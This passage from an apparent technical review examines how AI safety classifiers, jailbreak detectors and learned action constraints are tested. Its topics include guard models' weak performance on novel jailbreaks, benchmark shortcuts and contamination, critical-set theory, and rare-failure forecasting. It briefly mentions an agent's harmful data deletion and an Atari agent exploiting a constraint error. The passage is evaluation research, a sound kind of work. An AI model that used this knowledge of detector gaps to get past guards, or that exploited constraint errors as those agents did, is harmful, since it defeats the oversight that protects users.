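The collection probably makes retraining look easier than it would be against real attackers. About 3,000 of the attacks come from 76 jailbreak prompts, so a popular prompt appears repeatedly with different requests. The researchers also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

The retrained detector did poorly when jailbreaks changed suddenly. Piet and colleagues tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the collection. Among the attacks that got a harmful answer, it caught 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks. A second method, *active monitoring*, caught 51% and 79%. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, this method replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time, and checks how many different kinds of harm the chatbot now produces. Because it recognises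 a jailbreak by its effect, it can catch one with new wording, but only after at least one attack has succeeded.

Even slow drift could be a problem for the server agent. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, but the same deletion command can be permitted one month and forbidden the next if someone has moved the backups onto the volume it deletes. A constraint trained on its own decisions would keep permitting the command with growing confidence.

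### Too few permitted examples near the boundary

The monitors that Martin and Roger trained on hacking conversations also flagged chemical weapons requests and misinformation, although the question put to them was only about cyberattacks. The training data contrasted hacking with harmless requests but included no harmful requests that fell outside the rule. Anthropic's permitted list for its chemical weapons classifiers did include such requests. Similar gaps explain why Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged conversations about the news and why robot detectors stopped for a towel of a new colour.

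A lack of permitted examples can do even more damage when a developer sets the thresholds. Górski and colleagues first chose their thresholds to maximise F1 on the benchmark of commands. The benchmark had almost no safe text to cause false alarms, so the best threshold for crime was 0.025. With these thresholds, the classifier flagged every safe text in a separate collection.

Thresholds chosen on a collection with plenty of safe text reduced false alarms to 5.5% but lowered the average F1 on the commands from 0.700 to 0.496. The classifier had looked strong on the commands partly because that benchmark did not penalise blocking everything.

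### Why good test scores can hide a gap

A test set generated from the same constitution as the training data has the same gaps. A classifier can score 99% on it despite these gaps. Testing on more examples from the same generator makes that estimate more precise but does not reveal what is missing.

Mixing several datasets helps less than expected, because a classifier can learn to recognise a prompt's source, as the one-class detector T3 may have done with tweets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures this effect with 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The usual test trains a classifier on part of every dataset and tests it on the rest, while a stricter test holds out one whole dataset for testing.

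The usual test gave AUROCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than the stricter test, on a 100-point scale. Between 28% and 44% of the features that most influenced the classifiers were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. Another classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Even the stricter test may overstate the classifiers' performance, because the 18 datasets include only kinds of attack that researchers have collected.

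Test items can also end up in the training data. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 items in a public benchmark in their own training collection, so they did not use it for testing. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and an F1 of 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. A change of task may explain part of that drop, because protectai-v2 is a detector for prompt injection and the 200 prompts are plainly worded requests.

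### Guard classifiers on newly written prompts

Newly written prompts avoid the risk of overlap. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary research or business. Qwen3Guard-8B performed best overall, judging 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

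However, the two sets differ in more than novelty, because the public set contains about 500 harmless chats and the new set has only 10 harmless prompts. A guard that permits nearly everything gets the harmless chats right, so it scores much higher on the public set even if it is equally bad at catching harm in both. To remove this effect, the last two columns of the table show the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught, estimated from Young's totals.

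| Guard | Public prompts judged correctly | New prompts judged correctly | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The gap remains almost as large for the two strongest guards but disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B, because that guard caught few harmful prompts of either kind. Young's conclusion that every guard does substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too broad, but public benchmarks greatly overstate how well the leading guards handle these prompts.

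The cause is harder to establish. Some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, as Young suggests, but the new prompts are also more ambiguous. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. An honest vendor might send the same message, so a guard given only that message has little reason to block it.

### Gaps that the system would actually reach

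A constraint can be wrong about many actions without causing harm, as long as the system never chooses them. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, worked out where a constraint has to be right. They considered a controller that prefers some action $\pi(s)$ in each state $s$. If the constraint forbids that action, the controller takes the closest permitted one.

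An action is unsafe if it makes a later failure unavoidable. Let $a^*(s)$ be the safe action closest to the preferred one. For states where failure is still avoidable, the *critical set* is

$$Q_{\text{crit}}=\{(s,a):\ a\text{ is unsafe in }s\ \text{ and }\ \|a-\pi(s)\|\le\|a^*(s)-\pi(s)\|\}$$

The critical set contains the unsafe actions that the controller would rate at least as highly as its best safe option. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under a constraint that permits the best safe actions, the controller behaves exactly as it would under a perfect constraint if and only if the constraint forbids the whole critical set.

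Suppose an agent wants to delete 100 gigabytes of data, but deleting more than 60 is unsafe. Its best safe option is to delete 60, which is 40 gigabytes away from what it wants. The constraint must therefore forbid every deletion above 60 and up to 140 gigabytes. It could wrongly permit a deletion of 500 gigabytes without causing harm, because the agent would rather delete 60.

In a simulation of a hovering craft, a program learned a constraint from 196 steps, during which the craft failed four times. The set of actions it permitted was 43% too small. But the craft's actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the available range on average, because most of the errors concerned actions it had no reason to take. When the researchers made the craft prefer random actions, every unsafe action became critical and the program had to learn the whole boundary.

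The learner finds critical errors by letting the controller choose its own actions. If the constraint wrongly permits an unsafe action that the controller would choose, the controller takes it and fails, and that failure becomes the missing example. This is efficient in a simulator, but nobody could use it on real databases because each lesson requires a failure.

The same tendency makes average error rates misleading for any system that searches for the best option. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 ways to free disk space, and the constraint misjudges only one, a forbidden deletion that frees the most space. The constraint is wrong about 0.1% of the options, but the agent picks the forbidden deletion every time. The Atari agent that waited in the corner for the Coyote had found this kind of error. By contrast, the holes a verifier found in toxicity classifiers matter only if somebody can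 write a text that falls into one.

A developer should therefore test a constraint against the actions that the agent itself proposes, especially those with the highest predicted reward. A new model or goal changes these actions and therefore the critical set, so the developer should repeat the tests even if the constraint has not changed.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a constraint passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

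$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, if *n* tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. So 300 tests with no failures support a rate below 1%, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes 3 million. The same calculation applies to gaps in coverage, since a kind of case that makes up 1% of use has a 5% chance of being absent from 300 random samples.

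To put an upper bound on the share of violations that a constraint misses, developers need each of the $n$ tests to be a violation, so 3 million ordinary conversations would not work. Anthropic had 52 real dangerous actions for testing its coding classifier. Even if the classifier had caught all 52, the developers could only have concluded that its miss rate was below about 6%.

The tests must also be independent and representative of real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten scenarios may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and passing ten tests is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. If the test prompts come from a generator, the limit they put on the failure rate applies only to similar prompts. Someone must also recognise the failures, and a tester who considered the PocketOS backups adequate would have missed that one.

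A language model can also fail on an input it has already handled safely, because it chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

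An automatic judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless. There were so many answers that wrongly flagging 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of the requests appear to fail, even if every answer was harmless. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because only 17.9% of requests appeared to fail for another model, Olmo-3-7B. If the judge made mistakes equally often on both models, most of Llama's failures were real.

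Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead made a copy of each model that was more likely to answer harmfully, by altering its internal activity. They drew answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from the copy and estimated the original model's failure rate as

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the answer under the original and the copy. The same weighting corrects for artificially frequent crashes in a driving simulator. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000. But even an innocent rewording of a request could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is of little use in predicting the rates for others.

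### Estimating failures from near misses

A developer who cannot run 3 million tests may be able to run fewer and measure how close each came to failing. Traffic engineers do this at junctions where crashes are too rare to count. They record the time gap between vehicles whose paths cross, and estimate how often the gap would shrink to zero. Suppose 1 crossing in 100 has a gap under 2 seconds, 1 in 1,000 under 1.5 seconds and 1 in 10,000 under 1 second. Each half-second reduction in the gap is ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, about 1 crossing in a million ends in a crash.

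*Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics, explains when such patterns should continue. The largest values in big samples from many distributions follow one of a few standard shapes, so the most extreme cases in a small sample can help predict more extreme ones in a larger one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the theory to language models. For each query $x$, they measured the probability $p(x)$ that the model's answer shows the forbidden behaviour, which can be above zero even if no test has ever produced it. They converted this to a score,

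$$\psi(x)=-\log(-\log p(x))$$

and assumed that, among the highest scores, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in size. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

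Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the query set sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

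The average forecast error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In most of these tests, only one particular dangerous sentence counted as a failure, but smaller tests that counted a wider range of answers as failures also gave accurate forecasts.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones and that users do not adapt their queries to the model. The researchers checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in queries. Extrapolating from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would involve a millionfold increase, a thousand times larger than any they checked.

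Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that when the test set lacks a rare kind of input, the ten highest scores describe only the ordinary inputs, and the forecast line can fall far below the risk from the missing kind. They tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic, counting an answer as a failure if it started with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

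One approach is to change the model instead of the forecast. The training splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecasts the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It ignores any adjustment that would work by raising an input's risk, to discourage the model from becoming predictably dangerous. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and typically by a factor of 3.3 on toxic prompts. The training still needs examples of the rare inputs, or of something that affects the model in a similar way. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecast based on common inputs can work when the risk from rare inputs is almost unrelated to the risk from common ones.

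The measure of closeness must also reflect the real cause of failure. A deletion like the one at PocketOS could appear to have a wide safety margin if closeness were measured by the hours since the last backup.
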